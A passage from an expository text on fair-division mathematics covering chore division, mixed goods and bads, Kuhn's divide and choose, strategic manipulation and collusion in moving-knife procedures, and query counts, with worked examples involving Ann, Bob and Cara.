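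- If somebody else is the last to drop, the piece ends at or after her own dropping point, so it would have cost her at least C/m. The rest costs her at most (m − 1)C/m. With m − 1 agents left, she bears at most 1/(m − 1) of that, which is at most C/m.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara divide a burden that stretches from 0 to 1. Ann's cost density is 1, Bob's is 2x and Cara's is 2(1 − x), so the whole burden costs each of them 1. A piece that starts at 0 reaches a cost of 1/3 for Cara at 0.184, for Ann at 0.333 and for Bob at 0.577. Bob is the last to drop out, so he takes the piece from 0 to 0.577.

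The rest costs Ann 0.423, so she next drops out at 0.789, where the new piece costs her half of that. The rest costs Cara only 0.179, and she drops out at 0.701. Because Ann stays in longer, she takes the piece up to 0.789 at a cost of 0.211, and Cara takes the remainder at a cost of 0.045.

| | Bob's piece, 0 to 0.577 | Ann's piece, 0.577 to 0.789 | Cara's piece, 0.789 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's cost | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.378 |
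| Ann's cost | 0.577 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Cara's cost | 0.821 | 0.134 | 0.045 |

When the same three densities measured pleasure, Cara left first and Bob did best. Now that they measure burden, Bob leaves first because the left end bothers him least, and he envies Ann.

These figures assume the agents choose their dropping points in private. If they announce their drops aloud, Bob knows at 0.333 that he is the only one left, so he can drop immediately and bear a burden of 0.111. Ann's and Cara's caps still hold, since the cut is at or after the points where they dropped. But Cara ends up with 0.222 instead of 0.045 if Ann does the same in the next round. A referee who wants agents to take the pieces they planned should collect the dropping points in writing.

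### Costs that do not add up

If a larger share is never better, an agent can plan as she would for a good manna. She divides the knife's path into n slices that are equally bad for her, ending at t₁, t₂ and so on. When k − 1 others have left, she drops out at tₖ, or immediately if the last cut is already past tₖ.

The proof reverses the earlier containment argument. Anyone who takes a piece before her stayed in at least as long as she did, so when k − 1 others have left, the last cut is at or after tₖ₋₁. If she then takes a piece, it lies inside her kth planned slice and is no more burdensome to her than that slice. If she never drops last, she gets the remainder, which lies inside her last planned slice.

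For example, suppose three people share six hours of cleaning, and h hours are a burden of h² to one of them because she tires. Her three equal slices last two hours each, so she caps her burden at 4. If she applied the additive rule, she would stay in until the piece's burden to her was 12, a third of the total of 36. She might then have to clean for almost three and a half hours.

### Which guarantees mirror those for goods

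Reversing the sign of a utility function turns its best shares into its worst, so the two benchmarks swap places:

minMax(−u; n) = −Maxmin(u; n).

The moving knife has the same symmetry for any number of agents. Slices that are equally good under a utility function u are equally bad under −u, so an agent plans the same cuts in both cases. If these cuts guarantee her a utility of at least 2 when the manna is good, they guarantee her at least −2 when it is bad.

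Bid and Choose also has a version for burdens, in which the last to drop picks any share of the size on the clock. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that its guarantees mirror those for goods when there are two agents, but not always when there are three or more. They give no example, but one can be built from the baker's numbers. Suppose there are two jobs of equal size, and an agent doesn't mind either one alone but hates combining them. If she does x of one job and y of the other, her cost is 10 min{x, y}.

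With two agents, she can cap this cost at 3.3, the same number that the baker secures as a utility. With three agents the baker secures 2.0, but the worker can cap her cost at 10/7, or about 1.43, by planning to drop out at 4/7 and 6/7:

- If she drops last in the first round, she takes all of one job and 1/7 of the other.
- If one agent has left with a share of size 4/7, the worst case is that he took 4/7 of each job. She can then take 3/7 of one job and 1/7 of the other.
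- If both others have left with 6/7 of the total, the worst case is that 1/7 of each job remains for her.

The symmetry holds for two agents because each agent's share is what the other leaves. With three agents, one may have to choose after another has left with a share but before the third does, and this middle position has no counterpart.

*On the Complexity of Chore Division* (2017) proves that dividing a burden proportionally among n people takes at least on the order of n log n questions in the worst case, the same lower bound as for a cake.

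### When a growing share can get worse

Many mannas are mixtures of good and bad. *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven* (Segal-Halevi, 2018) gives the example of heirs dividing a taxed estate. A plot may be worth having to one heir and a liability to another, depending on their tastes and tax status.

In his 2019 slides, Moulin says that the moving knife works for goods or for bads but not for a mixed manna, and that it needs *co-monotone* utilities: all agents agree that more is better, or all agree that more is worse. The proof for monotone utility fails without this condition because extra land can make a slice worse, as with the tenant who paid rent.

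The additive proof requires only that any piece taken before an agent calls be worth at most R/m to her, where R is her value for what remains and m is the number of agents left. If R is positive, she can ensure this by calling the first time the piece is worth R/m, because its value starts at 0 and changes continuously, so it stays below R/m until then. The rest is still worth at least (m − 1)R/m to her, which is positive, and the induction works as before. Hill and Morrison list non-negative values among the procedure's implicit assumptions, but the guarantee holds without that assumption for an additive agent whose total value is positive.

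She must take the first opportunity. Suppose one of three heirs values four fields in a row at 2, −3, 1 and 3, a total of 3, so a third is worth 1. The piece behind the knife is first worth 1 to her halfway across the first field. Its value then rises to 2 and falls back to 1 a third of the way across the second field. If she waits for that point, another heir can take exactly the first field, leaving her and the third heir to share land worth only 1 to her.

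For additive agents whose totals are all negative, the last-to-drop rule works in a similar way, but an agent should now drop out the *last* time the piece reaches her fraction of the total. Segal-Halevi has an example with four uniform parts, which here are fields of equal length:

| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | −1 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −3 |
| Emil | 1 | −2 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
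| Fay | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Each heir should get a share worth at least −1 to them. The piece is last worth −1 to Dora two thirds of the way across field 4, to Emil halfway across it, and to Fay at the end of field 3. Dora's point comes last, so she takes everything up to it, which is worth −1 to her. Emil and Fay halve the remaining strip, which leaves Emil with −0.67 and Fay with −0.33.

If they had all dropped out the first time the piece was worth −1, Fay would have taken the first three fields. Dora and Emil would have had to share field 4, which is worth −3 to Dora and −2 to Emil. Segal-Halevi places the marks at these first points and uses the example to show that several procedures for preventing envy fail on a mixed cake.

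In later rounds, an agent may like what remains because somebody else has taken so much bad land. She can keep the same method by fixing all her points in advance. In this example, her first point would be the last position where all the land the knife has passed is worth −1 to her, and her second would be the last position where it is worth −2. If the first cut is at or after her first point, the land before the cut is worth −1 or less to her, so a piece from the cut to her second point is worth at least −1. If the cut is already beyond her second point, she drops out at once.

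Additive agents may therefore disagree about every field, as long as their totals have the same sign. Moulin's condition is stricter than they need. But the referee must know the sign of the totals to choose the right version of the rule, and neither version protects everyone if the signs differ.

Suppose a firm is worth 2 to one partner and −2 to the other, so that they are entitled to shares worth at least 1 and −1 respectively. If the first to call stop takes the piece, the partner who likes the firm can call at once and take nothing, which leaves the other with −2. If the last to drop out takes the piece, the partner who dislikes the firm can stay in to the end and take all of it, which leaves the one who likes it with 0. Neither partner would gain by doing this, but a guarantee has to hold even if the other partner acts out of spite or by mistake.

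Additive agents can avoid the problem by dividing each part that somebody likes among those who like it, and treating the parts that nobody likes as a burden. Everyone then gets at least 1/n of their total value. Segal-Halevi points out that this method isn't enough if each agent must receive one connected piece or if the division must be efficient. It also forces agents to reveal which parts they like, and it makes no sense if the value of one part depends on what comes with it.

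### Mixed manna without additive utility

Bogomolnaia and Moulin use the example of dividing ten hours of an activity to show how much harder the problem is when utilities are neither additive nor monotone. Ann's utility for x hours is x(12 − x), so six hours is best for her. Bob's is x(x − 6), so three hours is worst for him, and he would rather do nothing or a great deal.

A plan based on equally good slices no longer protects Ann. Five hours are worth 35 to her, so she might plan to stop the knife at 5. But if Bob calls at once and takes nothing, she must do all ten hours, which are worth only 20.

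Waiting until the piece is worth half of the total also fails. All ten hours are worth 40 to Bob, and the piece first reaches 20 after about 8.4 hours. If Ann calls at 7, he gets the remaining three hours, which are worth −9 to him.

Ann does better to aim for her minMax utility, which is 20. If she stops the knife at two hours, her utility is 20, and if Bob stops it earlier, she gets between eight and ten hours, worth at least 20. The same approach works for any continuous utility function and any number of agents, if the agent's minMax is positive. The agent picks a target r just below her minMax and, in every round, calls the first time the piece is worth r.

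Anything that others take before she gets a piece is worth at most r to her. If she never gets to take a piece herself, the n − 1 pieces taken and the remainder form a partition of the manna. Some share in it must be worth at least her minMax, by definition, and only the remainder can be. (The knife can't reach the end without her calling, because she would then have a partition in which every share was worth less than her minMax.)

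An agent whose minMax is zero or negative can call at the start of every round. Either she leaves with nothing, or the others do and she receives the whole manna. Bob can do this safely because he values all ten hours at 40, but it is dangerous for an agent who would hate to receive the whole manna. The moving knife therefore doesn't protect such agents in general, and if their utilities aren't additive, the last-to-drop rule may not help them either.

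### Kuhn's Divide and Choose

A rule that Harold Kuhn published in 1967 guarantees all these agents a fair share, whatever they like or dislike. It extends Steinhaus's three-person version of divide and choose to any number of people, as Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi (2019) explain in *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division*.

1. One agent, the divider, proposes a partition of the manna with one share for each agent still taking part. To be safe, she makes all the shares equally good for herself.
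2. Each of the others names all the shares he accepts. To be safe, he accepts every share worth at least his minMax for the original manna and the original n agents, and no others.
3. The referee gives as many agents as possible a share they accept, on condition that nobody left out accepts any of the shares given away. The divider accepts all of them.
4. The agents who received shares leave. The rest repeat the procedure with what remains.

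With three agents, Bob and Cara can each get a share they accept, and Ann, the divider, takes the third, unless Bob and Cara both accept only the same share. In that case, Ann takes one of the other two shares, and Bob and Cara use ordinary divide and choose on the rest.

With more agents, it is less obvious that step 3 can always serve somebody. A group of agents has a shortage if its members outnumber the shares that at least one of them accepts. If no group has a shortage, then by Hall's marriage theorem everyone can get an acceptable share. Otherwise, the referee sets aside the group with the greatest shortage (the smallest such group if there are several), together with every share that at least one of its members accepts.

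The agents outside the group can all get acceptable shares from those that no one in the group accepts. If some of these agents accepted too few of those shares for each to get one, adding them to the group would have made its shortage greater. The divider accepts every share, so she is never in the group, and at least she gets a share in each round.

The heirs can use this rule for their four fields. Each heir's minMax is −1, a third of that heir's total. Suppose Dora divides first. She makes field 1 one share, cuts each of the other fields in half, and puts one half of each into the second share and the other halves into the third. She values each share at −1. Emil values them at 1, −2 and −2, and Fay at 3, −3 and −3, so both accept only field 1.

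Dora takes one of the other shares and leaves. The rest is worth −1 to Emil and 0 to Fay. Emil divides it into two shares worth −0.5 each to him. One consists of field 1 and three quarters of what is left of field 4, and Fay chooses it because she values it at 2.25. Emil keeps the other.

### Why it secures minMax

Suppose an agent follows the safe strategy and has not yet received a share. She didn't accept any of the shares others took in earlier rounds, so each is worth less than her minMax to her. Those shares and the ones on offer in the current round together partition the original manna into n shares. At least one share in any such partition is worth her minMax or more to her, so it must be among those on offer.

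- If she is choosing, she can therefore accept at least one share. She either gets a share that she accepts or goes on to the next round, and the same argument applies there.
- If she is dividing, all the shares on offer are equally good for her, so each is worth at least her minMax. She gets one of them.

Someone receives a share in every round, so each agent eventually gets one. The proof does not assume that a larger share is better or that values are additive. With additive utility, an agent's minMax is 1/n of her value for the whole, so the rule guarantees the proportional share even if some agents value the whole positively and others negatively.

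The argument requires that a divider can always find equally good shares. With monotone utility, she can slide the cuts along a knife path until she values all the slices equally. But in a mixed manna, the value of a slice may rise and fall as a cut moves. With three slices, several positions of the second cut may make the last two equal in value, and their common value may jump as the first cut moves.

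Avvakumov and Karasev (2020), in *Equipartition of a Segment*, consider any continuous function that assigns a positive or negative value to each interval of a segment and 0 to empty intervals. They prove that, for any n, the segment can be cut into n intervals of equal value, some of them possibly empty. A divider can apply this result to any manna by imagining a knife that sweeps through it.

Mathematicians already knew this for additive functions, for functions that are never negative, and for any n that is a power of a prime, so six is the smallest number of agents for which the theorem was new. Cutting the segment into two equal slices and each of those into three equal parts isn't enough for six agents, because the thirds of one half need not match the thirds of the other. Avvakumov and Karasev instead keep track of every value at which an interval can be cut into three equal parts.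 They show that these values vary regularly enough that two neighbouring intervals have one in common. Their proof is topological and doesn't give a method for finding the cuts.

### What the order of dividing changes

Ann and Bob's ten hours illustrate the difference between dividing and choosing. Ann's maxmin partition is five hours for each agent, which gives her 35. Bob's is no hours for one agent and all ten for the other, which gives him at least 0.

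| Who divides | Hours in the two shares | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 and 5 | 35 | −5 |
| Bob, with equally good shares | 5 and 5 | 35 | −5 |
| Bob, with his Maxmin partition | 0 and 10 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, Ann chooses the ten hours and gets her minMax of 20. In the first row, Bob gets his minMax of −5. No rule could have given both of them their Maxmin. Bob gets 0 or more only if he does no hours or at least six, which leaves Ann with either ten hours or at most four. The most she can then get is 32, which is less than her Maxmin.

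The equally good shares in step 1 are thus a safe choice but not always the best one. The first divider can secure her Maxmin by proposing the partition that attains it. Nobody else can secure more than minMax, since the first divider may propose the partition that is worst for them, and the others may accept every share in it. One partition into equally good shares can also be better than another. If Bob divides the ten hours among three people, shares of equal length are worth about −8.9 each to him, but shares of two, four and four hours are worth −8 each.

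For some pairs of agents, no rule can guarantee both more than their minMax. A simplified version of an example in Bogomolnaia and Moulin's 2020 draft has two goods. One agent benefits only if she gets more than half of both goods or some amount below half of both. The other benefits only if he gets more than half of one good and less than half of the other. Each agent could divide the goods into two shares and benefit from either one. But any division that benefits one agent gives the other a worthless share, so no rule can guarantee both more than zero.

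Additive agents have the opposite reason to care about the order. The first divider gets exactly 1/n of her total, while the others may get more, so everyone would rather choose than divide. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi give a version for additive cakes in which the order doesn't affect what anyone receives. Each agent marks slices that she values equally, and the program uses the set of marks whose first cut is furthest to the left, breaking ties by later cuts. If three agents mark 0.3 and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.2 and 0.6, it cuts at 0.2 and 0.6.

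Kuhn's rule also requires agents to reveal little private information. A divider reveals only that she finds certain shares equally good, and a chooser only which shares he accepts, so a colleague who secretly enjoys one of the chores need not tell anyone. The rule cannot guarantee each agent an unbroken slice, because after the first round the next divider may have to divide scattered pieces, as Emil did with field 1 and the halves of three others.

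## What agents gain by waiting or colluding

The safe calling rule guarantees an agent a share even if she knows nothing about the others. If she knows their tastes, she can often get more by letting the knife pass her stopping point, but she then gives up the guarantee.

### Waiting for a larger piece

Brânzei and Miltersen give an example with two agents. Ann values the cake evenly along its length, and the other agent, here called Gus, wants only the last quarter. Under the safe rule, Ann calls at 1/2 and gets a piece worth 1/2 to her. If she knows what Gus wants, she can wait until 3/4 and get a piece worth 3/4 to her. Gus loses nothing, because he still gets the whole last quarter.

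Ann could also gain more at Gus's expense. If Gus follows the safe rule, he will call at 7/8, where the knife has passed half of what he wants. Ann's best reply is to call just before that, which gives her almost 7/8 and leaves Gus only slightly more than half of his quarter.

Waiting is risky for Ann if she may be wrong about the other agent. The table shows what happens if she plans to call at 3/4 and he follows the safe rule.

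| What the other agent likes | Where he would call | Ann's value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last quarter | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| The whole cake evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The right end more than the left (density 2x) | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| The worst case for Ann | just before 0.75 | 0.25 |

A rival with the same tastes does not harm her, because he calls at 1/2 and leaves her the other half. But if she waits, a rival who prefers the right end less strongly than she thinks can leave her with less than half. If she waits until point w, she gains w − 1/2 if he is still silent then and loses at most w − 1/2 if he has already called. If she cares only about her average result, she should therefore wait when she thinks he is more likely than not to stay silent until w.

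With three agents, it also helps to know when the others will call. When Ann divided the cake with Bob (density 2x) and Cara (density 2(1 − x)), Cara called first and got a piece she valued at 1/3. If she had known that nobody else would call before the knife reached 0.333, she could have waited until just before then and got a piece she valued at 0.556. Ann's value would have fallen from 0.408 to 0.333, and Bob's from 0.650 to 0.556.

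### A game with one threshold per round

If all the agents know each other's tastes, they can all reason this way. Brânzei and Miltersen suggest that countries dividing land after a war are often in this position. They study a simpler game because a full model, in which agents react to everything they see, seemed too hard to analyse.

Each agent has a list of n thresholds, one for each round. In a given round, she calls when the piece behind the knife is worth that round's threshold to her. She cannot change the list in response to who has left or where they cut. A fixed order of the agents settles ties. The lists form a *pure Nash equilibrium* if no agent could get a better piece by changing her own list while the others keep theirs. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses a list at random.)

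Their theorems assume strictly positive densities, so that every part of the cake is worth something to everyone. They don't cover Gus, who places no value on three quarters of the cake. Bob's and Cara's densities are zero only at a single point, so every slice still has some value to them and the proofs still hold.

Here is an equilibrium for Ann, Bob and Cara. Each row shows an agent's values for the three pieces, which are also that agent's thresholds.

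| | Cara's piece, 0 to 0.3 | Ann's piece, 0.3 to 0.7 | Bob's piece, 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Ann | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Bob | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

All three call at 0.3, and the tie-breaking order Cara, Ann, Bob gives Cara the first piece. Ann and Bob then both call at 0.7, and Ann wins the tie. An agent who calls earlier gets less of the same piece, while one who waits loses it to a rival without moving the cut.

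### Why an equilibrium leaves no envy

In every pure Nash equilibrium, each agent gets at least 1/n. An agent who got less could guarantee herself 1/n by switching to the original-share rule, which is to call at 1/n of the whole cake in every round, so her strategy was not a best reply.

In every round except the last, the winner also has a rival who calls at the same moment. Without one, the winner could raise her threshold slightly and take a longer piece that she values strictly more, so Cara's lone call at 0.184 could not be part of an equilibrium.

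These rivals prevent envy. If Cara preferred a piece that somebody took before her, she could call a moment earlier in that round and get nearly all of it, which she would still prefer to her own piece because values change continuously.

If an agent preferred a piece that somebody took after her, she could stay silent in her own round. Her rival would then take the piece she gave up, with the cut in the same place. If the rival had been due to win a later round, another agent who called at the same moment in that round would win it instead, with that cut also unchanged. Every cut before the piece she wanted would stay where it was, and she could call just before the end of that piece. She would gain by changing her list, so the original lists were not an equilibrium.

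The converse also holds. Given any envy-free division into single slices, let each agent use her values for the slices as her thresholds, and let ties go to the agents in the order of their slices. Everyone still present then calls at every cut, and nobody can gain by changing her thresholds. Walter Stromquist proved in 1980 that such a division always exists, so some tie-breaking order always produces an equilibrium.

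There may be many equilibria, however, and the agents may disagree about which is best. For Ann, Bob and Cara, cuts at *a* and 1 − *a* can arise in equilibrium for any *a* from about 0.268 to 0.333. All three get 0.464 at the lower end of this range, while at the upper end Bob and Cara get 0.556 and Ann gets 0.333.

Agents who know each other's tastes still don't know which equilibrium to play. Suppose Cara uses her list for *a* = 0.333, while Ann and Bob use theirs for *a* = 0.3. Ann and Bob call first, and Ann wins the tie and gets a piece worth 0.30, less than her proportional share. Playing an equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't give an agent the guarantee that the safe rule does.

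### Ties that leave no equilibrium

An equilibrium may not exist if the tie-breaking order is unsuitable. Suppose only Ann and Bob divide the cake, and ties go to Bob. In an equilibrium, both must call at the same point x, so Bob gets the left piece and Ann gets the right.

- Bob must like the left piece at least as much as the right, or he would let Ann take it. This requires x² ≥ 1/2, so x is at least 0.707.
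- Ann must like the right piece at least as much as the left, or she would call a moment earlier. This requires x to be at most 0.5.

No point satisfies both conditions. Brânzei and Miltersen prove the result with a similar pair of agents, one of whom values the last fifth of the cake at 0.8. If ties go to Ann instead, any cut from 0.5 to 0.707 works. If the agents have identical tastes, every order works. Otherwise, a referee would need to know their tastes to choose a suitable order.

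Brânzei and Miltersen avoid this problem with approximate equilibria. For every tie-breaking rule, even a random one, and every ε > 0, there are lists from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The agents receive the whole cake, and nobody values another's piece at more than ε above her own. The intended winner avoids a tie by calling just before everyone else. For example, Ann could plan to call at 0.599 and Bob at 0.6. Ann can then gain at most 0.001 by waiting, and Bob is happy with the right-hand piece, which is worth 0.641 to him.

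### Threats that nobody would carry out

Bob's plan to call at 0.6 keeps Ann from waiting, but carrying it out would give him a piece he values at only 0.36 and leave her one he values at 0.64. If he can change his mind while the knife moves, Ann should expect him to stay silent until 0.707, where he values both pieces equally. She can therefore wait until just before then and leave him a piece worth little more than half to him.

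A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium excludes such empty threats because each agent's strategy must be a best reply from every point in the game, including points that nobody expects to reach. *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) studies these equilibria for a large class of procedures in which agents cut and choose in turn and can respond to everything that has happened so far. The class includes a version of Dubins and Spanier's procedure that uses marks instead of a moving knife.

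These games may have no exact equilibrium, but for every ε > 0 they have an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the procedure is proportional, every agent gets at least 1/n − ε in this equilibrium, since otherwise she could gain more than ε by switching to her safe strategy. The referee can make the equilibrium exact by letting tie-breaking depend on the whole history of play.

The result on envy is less robust. Brânzei and colleagues construct an equilibrium with envy even for the Selfridge–Conway procedure, which prevents envy among three agents who follow its instructions. Brânzei and Miltersen also note that their own result can fail if thresholds may depend on which agents have left as well as on the round. However, Brânzei and colleagues give another procedure whose Nash equilibria produce exactly the envy-free divisions that give each agent a single slice.

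### Lies that an agent can find without knowing the others

Bu and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can both guarantee two agents their proportional shares and make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the other reports. This holds even if both agents value every part of the cake, and even if the rule guarantees only 97.5% of the proportional share. A referee can still influence how easily the agents find a profitable lie.

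The economists Troyan and Morrill call a lie *obvious* if it improves either the agent's worst possible outcome or the best possible one. Ortega and Segal-Halevi apply this test to the moving knife and to a version called *leftmost leaves*, in which all the remaining agents mark their stopping points at the same time in each round and the one with the leftmost mark takes the piece. Honest agents get the same pieces in both versions. But when a live knife reaches an agent's stopping point, she already knows that none of the others has stopped it, which she wouldn't know if they all marked at the same time.

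The table shows her options if she values the cake evenly and faces one other agent.

| Ann's choice | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous marks: mark 0.5 (honest) | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| Simultaneous marks: mark 0.75 | 0.25 | nearly 1 |
| Live knife at 0.5: call now (honest) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Live knife at 0.5: wait until 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With simultaneous marks, an honest agent can still hope that the other will take a tiny slice and leave her nearly everything, so no lie improves her best case. With the live knife that hope has gone by the time she has to call, and waiting is an obvious manipulation. (Bu and colleagues reach the opposite verdict on the moving knife because they assume that all agents report their tastes in full at the start.)

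Laboratory evidence partly supports this distinction. In the experiment that Ortega and Segal-Halevi ran with Kyropoulou, people were honest in 44% of cases under procedures without obvious manipulations and in 31% under the others. They also manipulated less often under leftmost leaves than under the last-diminisher method, by 29 percentage points with two opponents and 16 with three. But rates of honesty were also high under the Selfridge–Conway procedure, which is obviously manipulable, and Ortega and Segal-Halevi have no explanation for that.

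Marks should also be secret. *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol* (2012) points out that agents who see each other's marks lose their reason to be honest, because an honest agent's next mark always lies beyond her last one. Suppose Cara has left at 0.184 and Ann saw Bob's first mark at 0.8. If Bob is honest, Ann can wait almost until 0.8 in the second round without risk. She then gets almost 0.616, instead of the 0.408 she would get by calling at 0.592.

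Under the original-share rule, Ann can gain by lying even without seeing the marks. Bu and colleagues describe a lie that sometimes helps and never hurts. Suppose there are three agents and Ann values the cake evenly, but she reports a density of 1.5 up to 1/6, 0.5 from there to 1/3, and 1 for the rest. Her first mark stays at 1/3. If somebody else takes the slice from 0 to 1/9, her next mark moves from 0.444 to 0.5, and her piece grows from 0.333 to 0.389 if she is the next to leave. The lie can't hurt her, because every slice worth 1/3 on her false report is at least a third of the cake long. If she would have left last by being honest, she still leaves last and gets the same piece.

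Hartman and colleagues propose measuring a rule by how many other agents' reports an agent must know before she can find a profitable lie that cannot hurt her, and here that number is zero.

The equal-fraction rule, in which agents aim for an equal share of what remains, does better on this test. If every part of the cake has value to every agent, any lie that could help an agent could also hurt her. After the cut at 1/9, the same false report moves Ann's next mark from 0.556 to 0.583. She gets 0.472 instead of 0.444 if she calls first, but only about 0.417 if the other agent calls just before her. That is still more than her proportional share of 1/3, so an agent willing to risk only the surplus above that share might still lie.

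### Agents who arrive during the division

An agent can call only if she is there when the knife moves. Walsh (2011, *Online cake cutting*) considers an office party where some colleagues have to leave before others arrive. In his moving-knife procedure, a fixed number of agents, at least two, watch the knife in each round. Whoever calls takes the piece and leaves, and the next arrival joins the others for the next round. Everyone knows how many people will come, and an agent calls when the piece is worth 1/j of her value for the remaining cake, where j is the number of people without a piece, including those yet to arrive.

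In Walsh's example, each agent values one part of the cake evenly and the rest not at all. The first agent values the part from 1/2 to 1, the second the part from 1/3 to 1, and the third the part from 0 to 3/4.

1. The first two watch the knife. The second agent calls at 5/9, with a third of her total value, and leaves.
2. The third agent arrives and calls at 47/72, about 0.653, with half of what he still values.
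3. The first agent takes the rest, which is worth 0.694 to her.

The third agent values his piece at only 0.130 of the whole cake, because most of what he wanted was taken before he arrived. No procedure of this kind can prevent this or rule out envy, because somebody leaves with a piece before the last agent arrives, and that piece may be the only part of the cake the last agent wants.

If the remaining cake is worth r to an agent when she arrives and k people have no piece yet, she can still secure a fair share of it, r/k. She also never envies anyone who takes a piece while she is present. But arriving earlier can reduce what an agent receives. In another of Walsh's examples, an agent who comes last gets 2/3 of the cake's value, but if he comes second he calls early and gets only 1/3.

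The agents may know only an upper limit on how many people will come. In *Online Cake Cutting*, an earlier version of the paper, Walsh (2010) has them plan for the largest possible number. If fewer people come, the agents will have accepted smaller pieces than necessary, and whoever takes the rest benefits.

### Collusion before the others arrive

When everyone is present from the start, colluding agents cannot push an agent who follows the safe rule below her proportional share. With late arrivals they can. Suppose four people will share a cake and only the first two are present. Walsh describes how they could collude:

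1. Each signals silently when the slice behind the knife is worth 3/4 of the cake to them.
2. One of them calls "stop" only after both have signalled.
3. They divide the slice between themselves in private, with another moving knife.

Each colluder gets at least 3/8, compared with the 1/4 they could secure honestly. If they wait longer, each can get almost half. The procedure's guarantee to the others still holds, but it is worth little. If all four agents value the cake evenly, the two late arrivals must share the remaining quarter with the colluder who has officially received nothing, so each of them gets 1/12.

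Walsh prefers an online version of divide and choose. The first agent must cut a slice before the second arrives, and the second either takes it or leaves it to the cutter. The cutter has nobody to collude with when she cuts, so she cuts a fair slice. The second agent could still make a deal afterwards, but Walsh argues that a cautious agent would not give up a fair slice for a promise of compensation. His argument assumes that the two have not met beforehand and that neither will take any risk.

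In his simulations, online divide and choose also did much better than the online knife, both for the worst-off agent and on average, although the knife did slightly better when everybody was present from the start. He gave between 2 and 64 agents random tastes and ran 10,000 problems for each number of agents. The tastes were unrelated to one another, which disadvantages late arrivals. If all the agents had the same tastes, the online knife would do as well as the ordinary one.

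A referee who still wants to use a knife can make collusion harder by waiting until more people have arrived. One watcher outside the collusion defeats the plan, because she will call at her own stopping point, long before the slice is worth 3/4 to her.

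## Using questions in place of a knife, and unequal claims

The procedure can use questions instead of a moving knife. In each round of the leftmost-leaves version, the referee asks every remaining agent where she would stop the knife, and whoever names the leftmost point takes the piece.

Ann, Bob and Cara have densities 1, 2x and 2(1 − x). The referee asks three questions in the first round and two more after Cara leaves, for a total of five.

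With n agents, the total number of questions is n + (n − 1) + … + 2 = n(n + 1)/2 − 1, which is 54 for ten agents and 5,049 for a hundred. *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2026) gives a count one higher because it includes a question to the last agent. An agent whose values are not additive can also take part, by naming her planned stopping point tₖ in round k.

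### What the answers reveal

A live knife reveals the exact stopping point of the agent who calls, but only that the other agents' points lie further to the right. Someone watching Ann, Bob and Cara would learn that Cara called at 0.184 and Ann at 0.592, and that Bob was silent at both points. The marks made in answer to questions also reveal Ann's first stopping point, 0.333, and both of Bob's, 0.577 and 0.719, which show that Bob prefers the right end. With ten agents, the knife reveals 9 exact points and the questions reveal 54.

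If the answers are sealed, agents lose this privacy only to the referee, who still learns much less than a full density would reveal. The agents also have less to work out because, as Bogomolnaia and Moulin observe of Kuhn's rule, they don't have to form preferences over every possible share.

### Cut and evaluation questions

To compare procedures, researchers count questions in the *Robertson–Webb model*, which Jack Robertson and William Webb proposed in the 1990s. It has two kinds of question:

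- In a *cut question*, the referee names a number α, and the agent marks the point x where the slice from 0 to x is worth α to her.
- In an *evaluation question*, the referee points to an existing mark, and the agent states her value for the slice from 0 to that mark.

The referee's own work, such as sorting the marks, costs nothing. Most marks never become actual cuts in the cake.

If agents use fixed positions, the referee needs only cut questions, because in round k everyone marks k/n of the whole cake. The equal-fraction rule also requires evaluation questions. After Cara leaves, the referee has to learn that her piece is worth 0.184 to Ann and 0.034 to Bob before asking Ann to mark 0.592 of the whole cake and Bob to mark 0.517.

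Some versions of the model let a question start at any point of the cake. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (Cseh and Fleiner, 2017) shows that this changes the number of questions by at most a constant factor when utility is additive, because the value of a slice is then the difference between two values measured from 0. Subtraction fails for the baker on the curved tray. She values the first 0.5 of the tray at 0.25 and the first 0.75 at 0.5625, but the slice in between is worth 0.25 to her, not the 0.3125 that subtraction gives.

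An agent may also contradict its own earlier answers. In the usual remedy, which Arndt and colleagues describe, the referee ignores the contradictory answer and from then on uses any density that fits the agent's earlier ones. Honest agents keep their guarantee, because it holds whatever the others' densities are.

### Halving the group

In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a way to ask far fewer questions.

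1. Every agent marks the point that divides the cake into two halves of equal value to her.
2. The referee cuts at the middle mark. The half of the agents with the leftmost marks will share the left part, and the others will share the right part.
3. Each group repeats the procedure on its own part until every agent is alone.

Every agent in the left group values the left part at 1/2 or more, and only n/2 agents share it. The same holds on the right, so each agent still has at least 1/n to look forward to. (If n is odd, the agents mark (n − 1)/2 parts out of n, and the groups have (n − 1)/2 and (n + 1)/2 members.)

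Suppose Gus, who wants only the last quarter, joins Ann, Bob and Cara. Cara marks 0.293, Ann 0.5, Bob 0.707 and Gus 0.875. The referee cuts at Ann's mark. On the left, Cara marks 0.209 and Ann 0.25, so Cara takes the slice up to 0.209, worth 0.375 to her, and Ann gets 0.291. On the right, Bob marks 0.791 and takes a slice worth 0.375 to him, while Gus gets everything he wants. This takes eight questions, and asking for one piece at a time would take nine.

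The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. Each level of halving takes n questions, and there are about log₂ n levels. For 1,024 agents that makes 10,240 questions instead of 524,799.

Halving also works for monotone utility. An agent marks the midpoint of her plan, which is the end of her n/2-th planned slice. If she joins the left group, the cut is at or after this mark, so her first n/2 planned slices are intact. If she joins the right group, her last n/2 planned slices are intact. She can repeat this until one whole planned slice is left for her.

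### A linear number of cuts

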